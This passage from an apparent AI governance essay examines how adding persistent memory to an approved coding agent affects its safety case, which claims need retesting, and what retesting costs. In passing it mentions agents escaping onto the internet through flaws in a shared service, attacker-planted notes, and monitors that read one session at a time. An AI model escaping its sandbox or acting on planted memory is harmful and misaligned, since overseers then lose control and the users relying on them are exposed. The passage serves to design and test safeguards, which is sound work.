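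The claim that the agent cannot read these tokens therefore still holds if developers change the prompt, memory or planning, and probably if they change the model. It does depend on the sandbox, the vault and the intermediary program. OpenAI's agents escaped onto the internet through unknown flaws in a shared service, so developers should retest such boundaries when models become better at hacking.

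Isolation prevents theft of the token but not misuse of the access it gives. An agent allowed to send code to a repository can still send harmful code. Any claim that the agent will not do so must be supported by a separate control, such as human review.

### Adding memory to an approved coding agent

Suppose a company has approved a coding agent that starts every session with only the project's files and standing instructions. The company now wants to keep the same model but let the agent save notes and read them in later sessions.

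Adding memory to an agent changes at least five of the eight components in the record that Gertler and colleagues propose. Besides the memory itself, the agent gets a tool for saving notes, and the notes may act as standing instructions. The permission rules have to specify whether the agent can save a note without approval, and the logs have to include the notes.

The company then checks each claim in the safety case against the change.

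| Approved claim | What it relies on | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot read the company's access tokens | A vault outside the sandbox | Stands, because notes give the agent no new route to the vault |
| The agent cannot merge code without a person's approval | A rule on the server that stores the code | Stands, if the agent cannot edit the rule |
| The agent cannot carry out a serious cyberattack | Failed attempts that each began without notes | Needs new tests in which the agent keeps notes between attempts |
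| The agent refuses harmful requests | Tests with an empty memory | Needs new tests with notes from ordinary work and notes planted by an attacker |
| A monitor would notice a harmful plan | Tests of a monitor that reads one session at a time | Needs new tests once the monitor can also read the notes and their history |
| One session cannot affect another | Every session starts afresh | Withdrawn, because the new feature is meant to carry information between sessions |
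| Every copy of the agent starts in the approved state | Every copy has the same instructions | Withdrawn, because copies will build up different notes |

The first claim covers only tokens in the vault. If a user pastes a password into the conversation, the agent could save it in a note, so the company also needs a rule about what notes may contain.

The company should keep the memory feature out of the approved product until the agent passes the new tests. The tests should use a realistic history, because several experiments found that agents became less safe as they accumulated experience. One or two sample notes might not reproduce that effect.

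In its framework, OpenAI suggests a developer might argue that a model cannot cause harm because it lacks output channels or "mechanisms to persist sufficiently to execute the harm". Persistent memory could be such a mechanism. A developer who relied on its absence and later added it would have to withdraw that part of the argument, though limits on the model's output channels might still hold.

The company can replace a withdrawn claim with a narrower one. Suppose one session in 1,000 adds a false note to the memory. Without persistent memory, the error would affect only that session. If each note lasts for the next 50 sessions, about 5% of sessions will begin with at least one false note. If notes expire after ten sessions unless a person renews them, the figure falls to about 1%. The company can no longer claim that sessions are separate, but it can claim that an unreviewed note lasts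 for no more than ten sessions, and test whether the software enforces that limit.

The company can then release the feature to a few teams and watch indicators such as how often people correct or delete notes. If something goes wrong, it can turn the feature off and delete the notes, and the withdrawn claims will hold again for new sessions. But any code the agent wrote while relying on a false note will still be in the company's software, so the company has to check that too.

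### The cost of retesting

Most products have too many configurations to retest them all, and frequent testing can make each test worse. Anthropic (2026) reported in its log of policy changes that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late when its policy required them every three months. It later lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed elicitation.

Developers can reduce the cost of retesting by grouping changes according to the premises they affect. Suppose a safety case has 12 premises, and testing each one costs $20,000. A developer that makes 20 changes in three months and retests every premise after each change will spend $4.8 million. If 15 of those changes affect no premises and the other five affect only three in total, the developer can release those five together and test the three premises once, for $60,000.

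The labs already use parts of this approach. OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards from one release to the next. Google DeepMind may run lighter versions of its tests to decide whether a full assessment is needed, and Anthropic may analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. These practices make the reply plausible, but they do not show that a developer can reliably tell which premises a change affects.

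A mistake in sorting changes could hide the hazard the safety case is meant to find. A reviewer who treated the Nimrod's duct only as a source of heat, and its refuelling equipment only as part of the fuel system, could have approved both. The developer's staff may also want to classify a change as harmless so they can release it sooner. A sensible precaution is to assume that an unclear change affects a premise until someone shows otherwise, and to test the complete configuration regularly even if no single change seems to require it. In the example, one full test every three months would bring the cost to $300,000, about 6% of the cost of retesting everything each time.

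Grouping saves the least on trustworthiness arguments. Gringras found that changing only the wording of a scaffold's internal instructions could shift safety scores substantially, so almost any change to what the model reads could affect a premise about its behaviour. Grouping saves much more on claims about limits outside the model, because a new prompt or planning step does not alter a vault or a server's approval rule. A developer who expects to make frequent scaffold changes therefore has a financial as well as a safety reason to rely on such limits wherever they are sufficient.
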